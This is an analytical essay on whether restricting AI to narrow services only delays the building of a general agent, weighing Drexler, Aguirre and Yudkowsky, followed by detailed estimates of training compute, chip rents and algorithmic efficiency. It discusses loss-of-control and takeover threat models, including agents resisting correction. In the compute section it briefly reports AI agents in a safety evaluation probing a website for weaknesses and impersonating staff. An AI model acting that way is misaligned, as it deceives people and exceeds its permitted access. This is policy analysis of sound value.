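# The falling cost of building unsafe general AI and how long a narrow-services strategy can hold

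## Narrow services instead of a general agent, and why critics say this only buys time

A narrow-services strategy tries to avoid an AI catastrophe by restricting the kind of AI that people build. Developers keep building narrow services, which are AI systems for bounded tasks such as predicting protein structures or finding software flaws. They do not build a general agent, a single AI system that can pursue open-ended goals across most domains without step-by-step human direction. The feared catastrophe is usually loss of control, in which such an agent outperforms people at nearly everything, works towards goals its makers did not intend, and resists correction. A program that only translates text poses little of that danger, even if it translates very well.

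Critics can accept all of this, because their main objection is that the strategy can only delay the building of a general agent. Computing gets cheaper and training methods get more efficient, so a project that only a few companies can afford now will later be affordable for a mid-sized firm, and later still for a university department. Critics argue that somebody who never accepted the restriction will eventually build a general agent. The *window* is the time from the start of the restriction until an actor outside its control can afford to do so.

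### Three versions of the strategy

The fullest version comes from *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report by the engineer Eric Drexler for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Most writing on advanced AI at that time followed Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and imagined one agent that improves itself until nobody can oppose it. Drexler started from how companies make AI. Their research and development consists of many separate technical tasks, and AI systems perform a growing share of them. This process produces services, and Drexler called the eventual result Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a collection of bounded services broad enough that together they can do what a general agent would do.

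The collection is general because it includes a service for developing new services. When a client wants something that no existing system provides, some systems interpret the request and clarify it with the client, others propose designs, and others build and test a candidate. Adversarial reviewers then look for faults before anyone deploys it. The client gets a fixed product for the new task. This product does not need to be able to rewrite its own code, because development happens in other systems.

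Drexler considers the instruction to cure cancer, which had worried other researchers. In an example he takes from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, an agent with that single goal might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. In the services version, separate systems develop laboratory techniques, carry out experiments, model biological processes and compare competing proposals, and no one system is given the overall goal. Funders, physicians and regulators keep the decisions that law and ethics already assign to them. Drexler sees no clear technical advantage in giving the whole job to an agent.

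Drexler offered an engineering picture, while the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a political programme in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He thinks a system can safely have one or two of these properties if its makers can control it. He wants governments to stop developers from combining all three at or above the level of top human experts, and to steer them towards what he calls Tool AI. His proposed measures include hard caps on the computation used to train and run AI, strict liability for makers of systems that combine the three properties, and lighter rules for weaker or more specialised products.

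Not all of Aguirre's tools are narrow. He defines Tool AI as a mixture of narrow AI, general-purpose AI of roughly average human competence, and guaranteed control, and his examples include advanced coding assistants. His proposal is therefore looser than a strict *narrow-services regime*, a set of voluntary or binding rules under which actors build narrow services and refrain from building general agents. It also leaves more of the components of a general agent available. Buying time is part of his purpose, since he treats the restriction as provisional and writes that people may one day choose to build more powerful and more independent systems, once they have the science and the institutions to do so safely.

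Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI catastrophe since the early 2000s, offers the most reluctant version of the narrow-services strategy and also makes the objection to it. In a 2023 magazine essay, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, including those by governments and militaries. He suggested one possible exception, which would in effect permit a single narrow service. Developers could train AI solely to solve problems in biology and biotechnology, provided they didn't use text from the internet and stopped training before it started to talk or plan. He added that if the exception complicated matters even slightly, he would drop it and shut everything down.

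### Where a service stops and an agent starts

Drexler's 2019 report defines a service as a task that a system performs for a client. Drexler (2018), a conference talk also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, stressed that services work within bounded time and resources. His favourite example is translation. Knowledge of history, chemistry and human motives would improve a superhuman translator's work, but mathematically the translator would still be a function from one string of characters to another, with no goals for what happens afterwards. A system can therefore have broad knowledge and great skill and still be a service.

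The strategy also allows a degree of agency. When a listener asked Drexler at what point a service becomes an agent, he answered that nobody has a sharp definition. He was inclined to use "agent" for any system best understood as planning towards goals and interacting with the world. By that standard a self-driving car is an agent, but it is also a service, because its task ends with the trip. The strategy excludes systems that combine goals with no natural end point, competence across most domains, and action without a person choosing among the plans.

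Aguirre distinguishes narrow systems from general ones by how predictable their scope is. A chess program makes moves that no human could foresee, but it will never do anything except play chess. A general-purpose model's scope, by contrast, is uncertain. Developers trained GPT-4 to produce text and then discovered abilities they had neither predicted nor intended. A regulator could apply this test more easily than one based on goals, because nobody can determine a network's goals from outside.

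Neither criterion separates safe services from unsafe agents precisely, and Drexler concedes that there is no sharp boundary. The hardest case he gives in the talk is military. Tactical systems act at machine speed within a bounded mission. Planning systems propose strategies with different trade-offs among effect on the enemy, civilian deaths and international opinion, and a commander picks one. If the commander were removed and the planner's first choice went straight to the tactical systems, the combined system would look much like a general agent.

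Some of the work that people most want done may require the traits that the rules forbid. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, a 2019 essay on Drexler's report by the blogger Scott Alexander, raises three such doubts. There are few past examples to learn from in planning a defence against nuclear attack, so a system would have to rely on general knowledge of the world. Agents may be easier to train than services, if the best training is practice in a simulated world. And good thinking may itself involve agency, since a person working on a hard problem decides what to read and whom to ask. Drexler accepts that systems need broad knowledge and flexible learning but denies that they must be agents. Alexander left the question open. It matters because a regime would appeal much less to its own members if its services could not do the difficult jobs.

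### What Drexler predicts and what he recommends

Drexler presents his model as both a description and a prescription, and says the two align closely. They need to be considered separately, because the objection that narrow services only buy time applies to them differently.

Drexler forecast that broad, highly capable services "will (or readily could)" come before highly capable general agents. If they will, the world gets a period with powerful services and no general agents whether or not anyone plans it, but if they only could, someone has to arrange the order. He recommended arranging it through guidelines that keep developers on the services path, which he thought would be easy to adopt because engineering was already moving in that direction. He did not propose a ban, and he thought it likely that someone would build AGI "unless actively prevented".

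Drexler's forecast has only partly held up. He expected that different services, such as translation, theorem proving and aircraft design, would, or readily could, run on substantially distinct systems. Alexander made the same point at Slate Star Codex in 2019, arguing that Google Translate and the Go-playing program AlphaGo were two different AIs and that nobody had a reason to write a single one that did both jobs. By March 2025, Aguirre was describing single models that write code, analyse images and work through scientific problems, and companies that were putting vast resources into making such models autonomous. A general model that answers bounded requests can still be described in Drexler's terms, but those terms fit less easily with the fact that developers found generality commercially attractive and pursued it directly. A narrow-services regime therefore has to rest on rules, because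 it cannot count on the market to produce the order of events that Drexler predicted.

### What it costs to train a model and to run one

Almost every prominent AI system today is a neural network, which turns an input into an output by doing arithmetic with a huge set of numbers called weights. During training, software repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the outputs score better on some measure, such as accuracy in predicting the next word of a text. Running the model, also called inference, means applying the weights to a new input. A developer can freeze the weights after training and run as many copies of the model as the available chips allow.

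*Training compute* is the total number of FLOP, or single arithmetic operations on a chip, used to train a model. FLOP per second instead measures the speed of a chip or data centre. Aguirre estimates that the general models of early 2025, such as those in the GPT, Claude and Gemini series, took about 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP to train. He reckons that if every person on Earth did one calculation every five seconds without a break, they would need around a billion years to do that many.

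Using a model once takes far less computation than training it. By Drexler's figures, training a translation system of his day took roughly 10^21 FLOP, and translating a sentence took about 10^11 FLOP. The owner could therefore translate about ten billion sentences before using as much computation as the training did. A computer that performs 10^15 FLOP per second would finish that training in about twelve days, but it would need more than 300 years to train a general model that requires 10^25 FLOP, so developers of general models spread the work over thousands of chips.

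The general models of early 2025 used 10,000 to 100,000 times as much training compute as Drexler's translator. Because of that gap, a legal ceiling on compute could conceivably restrict general models and leave many narrow services alone. The critics expect the gap to shrink, since cheaper chips lower the price of each FLOP and better methods reduce the number of FLOP needed for a given capability.

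Somebody must pay the large cost of training a general agent once, while the smaller cost of running it recurs with every hour of work. Anyone who obtains the finished weights pays only to run them. That can still be expensive. Developers of recent models get better answers on hard problems by using more computation on each one, and Aguirre notes that this comes at a steep cost.

### The objection

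Yudkowsky set out the argument in 2022, in a numbered list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. His fourth point answers people who propose that humanity decide not to build AGI. He argues that chips suitable for AI are everywhere and that researchers keep improving their algorithms and publishing them. He guessed that two years after the leading developer gains the ability to destroy the world, five others would have it too. Weaker and weaker actors, with ever smaller shares of the world's computing power, could then gain it as well. If all the powerful actors refrained together, they would only delay this outcome, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide.

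Yudkowsky's fifth point concerns weak or narrow AI. When people ask why developers don't use AI only for some task that seems safe, he has two replies. Often the task requires powerful thinking that is not safe. More often, the restriction does not stop a rival who accepts no restriction from destroying the world six months later. He compares such a limited system to a sponge, which is perfectly safe but stops nobody. He therefore claims that someone must carry out a *pivotal act*, an action large enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that causes catastrophe, and that no system weak enough to be safe can do it.

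His condition is strict because it requires halting both hardware and software progress. Halting only one would lengthen the window but not keep it open indefinitely. Suppose, for illustration, that chips never improve again but better methods halve the required training compute every year. A training run that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a million after ten years. Yudkowsky's own 2023 proposal accounts for this by calling for a ceiling on training compute that falls over the years as training methods improve.

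Written out in full, the objection has five premises:

1. The regime does not bind everyone.
2. The cost of building a general agent keeps falling.
3. So the number of actors able to build one grows.
4. One of them builds an unsafe general agent.
5. Narrow services can neither stop that agent nor protect people from it.

If all five premises hold, the regime only delays the catastrophe. That conclusion depends on every one of them, so each is worth testing separately.

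**Does the regime bind everyone?** Critics assume it would not, and history gives them some support. Aguirre agrees that a country's ban on developing a technology generally fails if developers can move abroad. But a regime does not need every government's signature if it controls something every builder must have. Aguirre points out that a single company, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips, and that another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of those chips. If a working chip accounting system caught deliberate test violations, that would be strong evidence against the critics' premise. A large state that stays outside the regime and can already afford to build a general agent would be worse for the strategy than anything in Yudkowsky's argument, because the strategy would then buy no time, however slowly costs fell.

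Whether the cost keeps falling is an empirical question. Signs of a slowdown would be chips whose price per operation stops dropping, or new methods that stop reducing the compute needed for a fixed capability. Evidence that the best methods help only in very large training runs would also count, because such methods help rich developers and do little for the small builders the objection is about. Drexler writes in his abstract that strongly self-modifying agents lose their usefulness even as they become easier to build. He expects the services to lower the barrier, since a system able to develop any service could also develop an agent.

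**Does the number of able builders grow?** Falling costs imply more able builders only if money is the main obstacle. Builders also need skilled people, data and physical access to chips, and a regime can make each of these harder to get. The premise that the number grows would look weak if earlier capabilities had stayed with two or three developers long after the computing for them became affordable. Drexler again sides with the critics, calling the ability to build diverse AI systems at any given level of technology "almost unavoidable". He warns that without constraints on the system as a whole, people will be able to build radically unsafe things. Unlike Yudkowsky, he also sees the spread as an advantage, because many independent systems of similar ability can check one another and no single one holds a monopoly on advanced capability.

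Drexler and Alexander disagree about whether someone will build an unsafe agent. Drexler argues that general agents offer no compelling value once services can do the same work, so the motive to build one fades as more people become able to. Alexander, at Slate Star Codex, wrote that if services are less effective than an agent would be, there will eventually be pressure to build the agent, and he could not see why Drexler thought otherwise. A participant in an online discussion of CAIS predicted that if researchers found one learning algorithm that works for everything, somebody would use it to build an agent, because the agent could bring economic benefits that services had not yet captured.

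The world can tolerate more actors able to build a general agent if their motive to build one is weaker, but the motive has to weaken a great deal to offset a large increase in their number. Suppose N actors can build a general agent, and each has the same independent probability p of building an unsafe one in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 1 percent, the risk is about 5 percent a year with five actors and 63 percent with a hundred. To bring the risk for a hundred actors back to 5 percent, p would have to fall to about 0.05 percent, a twentieth of its former value. These numbers are only illustrative, and real actors copy each other, so their choices are not independent. Still, the calculation shows that making agents a poor investment for sensible companies is not enough for Drexler's strategy, because the outcome depends on the least sensible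 actor who can pay to build one. The premise could also fail in another way, however. If researchers use the delay to learn how to build general agents safely, and the method is cheap enough that latecomers adopt it, then catastrophe does not follow when someone builds an agent.

Drexler relies mainly on the argument that narrow services could help the world stop or survive a dangerous agent. If advanced services exist for years before the first such agent appears, people can use them to simulate attacks, design defences and give defenders a large advantage in resources. An extremely capable agent may then still lack the overwhelming superiority that Bostrom's scenarios assume. Drexler calls his account an abstract sketch. Yudkowsky's denial that any weak system can do enough is just as sweeping, and he argues for it mainly from the absence of known examples. Defensive services that held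 up when hostile testers attacked them with the strongest agents available would be evidence against the critics, but success against today's agents would be weaker evidence about stronger ones.

Someone who gives each of the five premises a probability of 80 percent, assuming that the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion about 33 percent, which makes the objection serious but well short of proven. Even if all five premises are true, it matters how long the delay would be. In his 2023 essay, Yudkowsky guessed that making superhuman AI safe could very reasonably take at least thirty years. On that estimate, a three-year delay would be close to worthless, while a forty-year delay might be long enough to finish the work.

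## How much computing a general agent needs and what it costs

Critics of a narrow-services regime say that the cost of building a general agent keeps falling. The current cost is unknown because nobody knows how much training compute such an agent takes. But we can calculate the price of a given amount of compute, and the largest training runs so far and the human brain provide some evidence about how much is needed.

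### What goes into the bill

A short formula converts training compute into dollars. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, use this version:

compute bill = training compute ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak chip speed is the most FLOP per second a chip can perform. A real training run achieves only a fraction of that speed, called utilisation, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Dividing by 3,600 converts seconds to hours. The cost of a whole project also covers staff, data and experiments, including those that fail.

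Nvidia's H100, the company's main AI chip before its Blackwell generation, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40 percent utilisation, it performs 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 690,000 chip-hours, or 100 days on 290 chips. At $2 to $3 per chip-hour, the run costs $1.4 million to $2.1 million.

Forty percent is a generous assumption. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent for the main phase of training. They assume less for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, because the model has to produce a lot of output. At 15 percent, the $1.4 million run would cost about $3.7 million. The estimates below use 40 percent, so they are likely to be low.

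Only some of these terms fall over time. Better methods and faster chips lower the cost, but utilisation can't rise above 100 percent. The price of a chip-hour depends on supply and demand, and it rose for much of 2026. Better chips don't lower engineers' pay, which may well rise if more companies compete for the same people.

Experiments can cost far more than the final training run they prepare for. Developers first try out ideas on smaller models, generate training data, and train models that they never release. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6 percent of it. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Final runs took 22.6 percent of MiniMax's computing spending and 12.3 percent of Z.ai's. The three companies therefore spent roughly four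 to ten times as much on computing overall as on their final runs.

A latecomer might avoid much of this expense by learning what works from the leaders' publications and products. That would support the critics' case. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's does not. MiniMax's share may also be as low as 12 percent without its Hailuo models, whose training costs Denain and Wu could estimate only loosely. With data from only three companies, it seems safer to assume that a latecomer also pays several times the price of the final run.

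### The largest training run on record

Epoch AI lists the training run for Grok 4, xAI's general model, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. On the assumptions above, that is about 350 million H100-hours, or 145,000 chips running for 100 days. At $2 to $3 per H100-hour, the run would cost between $0.7 billion and $1 billion.

That estimate is becoming outdated, because it rests on a run that has been the largest known since at least September 2025. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a forecasting question about whether anyone will reach 10^27 FLOP before June 2027, named Grok 4 as the largest run that month, and Epoch still listed it as the largest in July 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold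 a year since 2020. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so larger runs have probably taken place since Grok 4. One more year of that growth after Grok 4 would mean a run of 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, costing $3.5 billion to $5.2 billion.

The leading developers can afford that. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

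Grok 4's compute is an upper anchor only because no published estimate of a real run is higher, and a general agent might need more. In November 2026, Epoch tested six models, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities, on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it sets for an employee. Such failures could come from poor training methods as well as too little compute. The same models are not far from agency, though. In October 2026, AI agents taking part in an outside firm's safety evaluation probed Epoch's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff. With today's methods, a run of Grok 4's size looks more like the minimum a general agent would need than the maximum.

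### What the brain suggests about the minimum

Researchers have used the human brain to guess how little computing a general agent might need, because the brain can pursue open-ended goals across most domains with modest resources. Drexler compares narrow AI programs with the parts of the brain that do similar work. His reference machine performs 10^15 FLOP per second and cost $150,000 in 2017.

One of Drexler's examples is a program that sorts images into a thousand categories. At a human pace of ten images a second, it uses about 10^10 FLOP per second, or one hundred-thousandth of the machine's capacity. The visual cortex makes up more than a tenth of the brain, so if the same task occupied 1 percent of that region, it would take about a thousandth of the brain, and the machine would have a hundred times the brain's capacity. The same method gives ratios of a thousand for speech recognition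 and a hundred for translation. Drexler concludes that the machine probably equals or exceeds the brain in raw computing capacity.

The weak step in Drexler's argument is the share of the brain he assigns to each task. As he acknowledges, no part of the brain does exactly what an image classifier does. Even early visual processing draws on context and attention from elsewhere in the brain. He invites readers to substitute their own percentages. His conclusion holds even if the percentages change fairly substantially, but it depends on the assumption that the rest of thinking is no harder, per unit of brain, than seeing and hearing.

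Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* and put most weight on a different method, which estimates the total from signals between brain cells. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections across which neurons signal. If each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, about 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal's effect, which gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. He thinks learning and the brain's other forms of signalling probably fit within that range, though he is least sure about learning.

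Other methods give very different answers. Scaling up from the retina, Carlsmith gets 10^12 to 10^20 FLOP per second, depending on how much he assumes the retina does and how he extends the result to the rest of the brain. Some detailed neural-network models of single neurons would imply about 10^21. Overall, he thinks 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and he puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10 percent.

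These estimates cover what it takes to run a brain-like system, and Carlsmith warns that creating one is a substantial further challenge. People often estimate the computing needed for training by multiplying the speed needed to run the system by the time a person takes to grow into a competent adult. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so at 10^15 FLOP per second a lifetime of learning comes to about 10^24 FLOP, the size of the training run priced above at $1.4 million to $2.1 million.

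If 10^24 FLOP were enough with known methods, somebody would probably have built a general agent already. Aguirre estimates that the general models of early 2025 used 10 to 100 times that much, and that Grok 4 used 500 times as much. The lifetime figure assumes a learning method that nobody has found yet. Carlsmith mentions AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing about five million games against itself, while a person who played ten games a day for 70 years would play about 256,000.

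Another objection is that a child does not start from nothing. Evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, and the lifetime figure leaves that out. Defenders of the comparison reply that evolution corresponds to the researchers' search for a good learning method, while a lifetime corresponds to the training run. If so, the search adds to the cost of experiments rather than the cost of the training run. That cost may be very large for whoever goes first and small for anyone who copies the result.

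An estimate based on the brain could also be too high. Carlsmith compares his method to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough but not how few a better engineer would need. Evolution had to fit the brain into a skull, power it on food, and improve it without redesigning it from scratch. An AI developer has none of those constraints, and a dangerous agent may not need everything that a brain does. The figure of 10^24 FLOP is therefore a rough indication of how far better methods might eventually reduce the requirement, not a forecast or a strict minimum.

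### The sums at late-2026 prices

The usual assumption of $2 to $3 an hour for an H100 is now slightly low. In mid-October 2026, an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), while the median advertised price was $3.53. The table covers only the cost of the final run, and the brain-based rows assume thirty years of learning.

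| Basis of the figure | Training compute (FLOP) | H100-hours | Cost at $2.74 | Cost at $3.53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain at 10^13 FLOP per second | 10^22 | 6,900 | $19,000 | $25,000 |
| Brain at 10^15 FLOP per second | 10^24 | 690,000 | $1.9 million | $2.5 million |
| Brain at 10^17 FLOP per second | 10^26 | 69 million | $190 million | $250 million |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 350 million | $950 million | $1.2 billion |
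| Brain at 10^21 FLOP per second | 10^30 | 690 billion | $1.9 trillion | $2.5 trillion |

Experiments would add a great deal to the cost of the final run. If final runs make up 10 to 23 percent of the computing bill, as they did at the three companies, a 10^24 FLOP project costs about $8 million to $20 million at the lower price. A project of Grok 4's size costs about $4 billion to $10 billion. A small firm could raise the first sum, but only very large companies and governments could afford the second.

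The brain-based rows alone run from the price of a used car to nearly two trillion dollars, so no single row is reliable by itself. Evidence from existing models counts for more than evidence from neuroscience because it concerns methods developers already have. It suggests that a general agent built today would cost at least about as much as Grok 4. The critics' case therefore depends mostly on how quickly that cost falls.

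If a finished agent needed 10^15 FLOP per second, two or three H100s could run it for about $7 an hour. At 10^17 FLOP per second, it would cost less than $700 an hour. Someone who copied the weights could therefore afford to run the agent at almost any compute requirement in the table except the one in the last row.

### Better chips and dearer rents

According to *Trends in AI*, AI chips' performance per dollar has grown 49 percent a year since 2023, in constant 2025 dollars. At that rate, the hardware cost of a fixed amount of computing falls by a third each year and halves in 1.7 years. But performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to account for most new spending.

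A longer comparison supports this trend, for which a single three-year jump would be weak evidence. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300, a recent Blackwell product, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its launch in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. That makes it about 37 times more cost-effective. Over roughly nine years, this is again a gain of close to 49 percent a year.

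The largest training runs have nonetheless become more expensive, by a factor of 3.5 a year on Epoch's figures. Their cost has risen because developers have increased training compute much faster than chips have improved. The objection to narrow services concerns the cost of reaching a fixed capability, which can fall even while the largest runs become more expensive.

Renting chips, however, became more expensive in 2026. A one-year contract for an H100 cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. At those rates, the price of the 10^24 FLOP run rose from about $1.2 million to $1.6 million, even though the H100 was already an old chip. Chips for immediate rental sold out. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported in October 2026 that rents had risen since January by 35 percent for the H100, 120 percent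 for the newer B200 and 160 percent for the H200. Rents for the six-year-old A100 had also risen.

According to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026), Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in November that customers renewing long rentals of older chips had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. She also said that the price of tokens, the units of text by which AI companies bill their customers, had fallen nearly 60 percent since May. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) attributes the fall to cheaper open-source models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Lower token prices make a model cheaper to use, but they don't reduce the cost of renting thousands of chips to train one.

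Shortages extended well beyond chips. SemiAnalysis found that demand had also raised the prices of computer memory, fibre-optic cable, data-centre space and gas turbines for generating electricity. Power is likely to remain a problem. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that leading systems' performance per watt improved by 34 percent a year, while performance per dollar improved by 49 percent. If both trends continue, each year's chips will need about 11 percent more power per dollar spent than the previous year's. New supply is slow to arrive, since a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build.

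By the end of the year, the shortage showed signs of easing. tradingcenter.it's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis* relays a report that rents for the newest Blackwell chips fell 10 percent in November. Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, adds that SpaceX had cut its rents and that Anthropic had returned chips. Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that prices were falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips and rising for large, well-networked clusters. He has an interest in that market, and his remark is weaker evidence than a price index would be. If he is right, the 290 chips for a 10^24 FLOP run were getting cheaper, while the 145,000 chips for a run of Grok 4's size were getting more expensive.

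Chip rents have plenty of room to fall once supply catches up. A $40,000 chip that runs around the clock for six years costs its owner about 76 cents an hour, before electricity, networking, buildings and interest. The purchase price could fall too, because Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of every dollar of sales after direct costs. If competition cut that to 50 cents, the same products would sell for half as much. A fall of about a third a year is therefore a reasonable long-run guess for the price of computing, but it can be badly wrong for a year or two at a time.

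A narrow-services regime could make computing cheaper. The companies that train general models are among the largest buyers of chips, and their demand pushes up the rent that everyone else pays. If they stopped training those models, and narrow services did not take up the spare capacity, the price of a chip-hour would fall for everyone, including anyone who ignored the rules.

### How many chips exist, and who has them

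A builder with enough money still has to find chips to rent or buy. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from about 6 in 2023. At the current rate, about 60 percent of all the computing power ever sold is less than a year old. If production stopped, the existing stock would remain.

Much of that stock does not belong to the best-known developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Their share may well grow, since Anthropic's spending on computing is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. For now, though, an agreement among those five companies would probably cover less than half of the world's AI computing power.

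Some of the rest is in China. In October 2026 a provider there quoted 14.58 yuan, or about $2, per chip-hour for H100s on a five-year lease, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*. China also has large sites that run on its own chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the computing capacity of about 105,000 H100s. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which Epoch rates as equal to 1.5 million H100s. If all of Horinger's chips could work on one training run as efficiently as the H100s in the calculations above, they would finish a run of Grok 4's size in about four and a half months.

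The protection that scarce chips can offer depends on which anchor is closer to the truth. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom shipped Google-designed processors with the computing power of about 2 million H100s. Over 100 days, that one quarter's output could support about 14 simultaneous training runs of Grok 4's size, or nearly 7,000 runs of 10^24 FLOP.

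## How fast better methods and data reduce the computing needed

The hardware cost of computing falls by about a third a year, while the amount of computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds a year or more, according to most published estimates. Software progress therefore probably contributes more than cheaper hardware to the falling cost that the critics cite, but researchers measure it less well.

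*Software efficiency* is the factor by which better methods and data cut the training compute needed for a fixed capability. Suppose a developer uses 10^25 FLOP to train a model that passes a difficult exam. A year later, a newcomer trains a model that passes it with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, thanks to a better network design and cleaner training text. Software efficiency has risen fourfold. At $2.74 per H100-hour, the cost of the final training run has dropped from about $19 million to just under $5 million. If chips also deliver 49 percent more performance per dollar and rental prices fall to match, the cost drops to about $3.2 million, because the two gains multiply.

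The newcomer could instead use the full 10^25 FLOP and get a model that would have taken 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train with the old methods. Researchers call the 4 × 10^25 figure effective compute.

### Catching up and going first

The *catch-up rate* is how fast the compute needed for a capability falls after a developer first reaches it. The *frontier rate* is how fast better methods and data make new capabilities possible with a given amount of compute. Catching up is usually easier because a follower knows that the capability is achievable, can often read how the pioneer did it, and can sometimes train on the pioneer's outputs.

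*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. At the frontier, performance came mostly from compute. The best model of the last period had almost 5,000 times the training compute of the best model of the first, and the paper's regression attributes 88 percent of its performance to that compute.

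Well below the frontier, however, the compute that major developers needed to score 15 percent, after a correction for guessing, fell 50-fold. The first model passed that mark in January 2023, so the fall was at least sixfold a year. With small developers included, the drop was close to 8,000-fold, or more than 35-fold a year. The methods that all developers shared improved much more slowly, by a factor of 7.5 over roughly 20 months, or about 3.5 times a year.

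The largest of these numbers, the 8,000-fold figure, depends on the model with the lowest reported compute. A mistaken compute estimate, or a model trained for the test, would distort it more than the others. Critics of a narrow-services regime might still prefer it, since a single builder is enough for their argument, but a model that scores 15 percent is far from a general agent.

Another reason for caution about catch-up rates is that an outsider may have nobody to catch up with. If everyone inside a regime refrains from building a general agent, an outsider who wants one must build it first, so the frontier rate applies. Critics can answer that general models already have most of what such an agent needs, so only the rest is new. That argument is stronger for abilities such as coding, which existing models already have, than for working reliably for weeks without direction.

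### Two ways to measure the rate

The simplest way to measure catch-up is to pick a capability level, find the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and plot their compute on a logarithmic scale against their release dates. The slope of the best-fitting line gives the yearly rate. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) made an early measurement of this kind for image recognition. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 1.7 each year.

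The measured rate at which better methods reduce the computing needed depends heavily on the performance threshold the researcher picks. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculated that choosing an easy or a difficult threshold could change the pace Hernandez and Brown estimated by about a factor of ten. Developers can reach an easy threshold early by adding compute, which makes later methods look less impressive.

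The trend line is even harder to draw for language models. Many important models are left out because they have no reliable compute figure, and a line may rest on only two to eight points. The method also selects the model that used the least compute at each level of performance, so a model whose compute is underestimated sets the trend, while an overestimate usually has no effect. Short gaps between releases can also produce absurd results. Anson Ho, who reviewed the published estimates for Epoch AI in February 2026, gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated over a year, that fivefold monthly gain becomes a gain of 5^12, or about 244 million times.

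The alternative is to fit a statistical model to many AI systems at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper by Ho and colleagues, combines scores from many tests into one capability scale and assumes this relationship:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is the capability gained from a tenfold increase in compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. If k is 10 points and b rises by 5 points a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by half a power of ten each year, or a factor of about 3.2. If k were actually 5 points, it would fall by a factor of 10. A modest error in k therefore changes the result a great deal, and Ho's team had only twelve models to estimate it from, all from Meta's Llama families.

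Statistical estimates also depend on assumptions about which companies have the best methods. In an earlier paper, Ho assumed that software quality was the same at every company on a given date, which he now calls clearly false. If the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, the calculation can't easily separate the effects of compute and methods. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that correcting for this might lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

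Both approaches share two other weaknesses. Developers train their models to do well on popular tests, so a later model's score may overstate its usefulness elsewhere. Public records also contain little information about the compute used for post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, when developers train it to follow instructions and reason through problems. Leaving out this stage can hide real progress, but it can also make a newer model look more efficient than it is if its developer used compute that nobody counted.

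### From 3 times a year to 60

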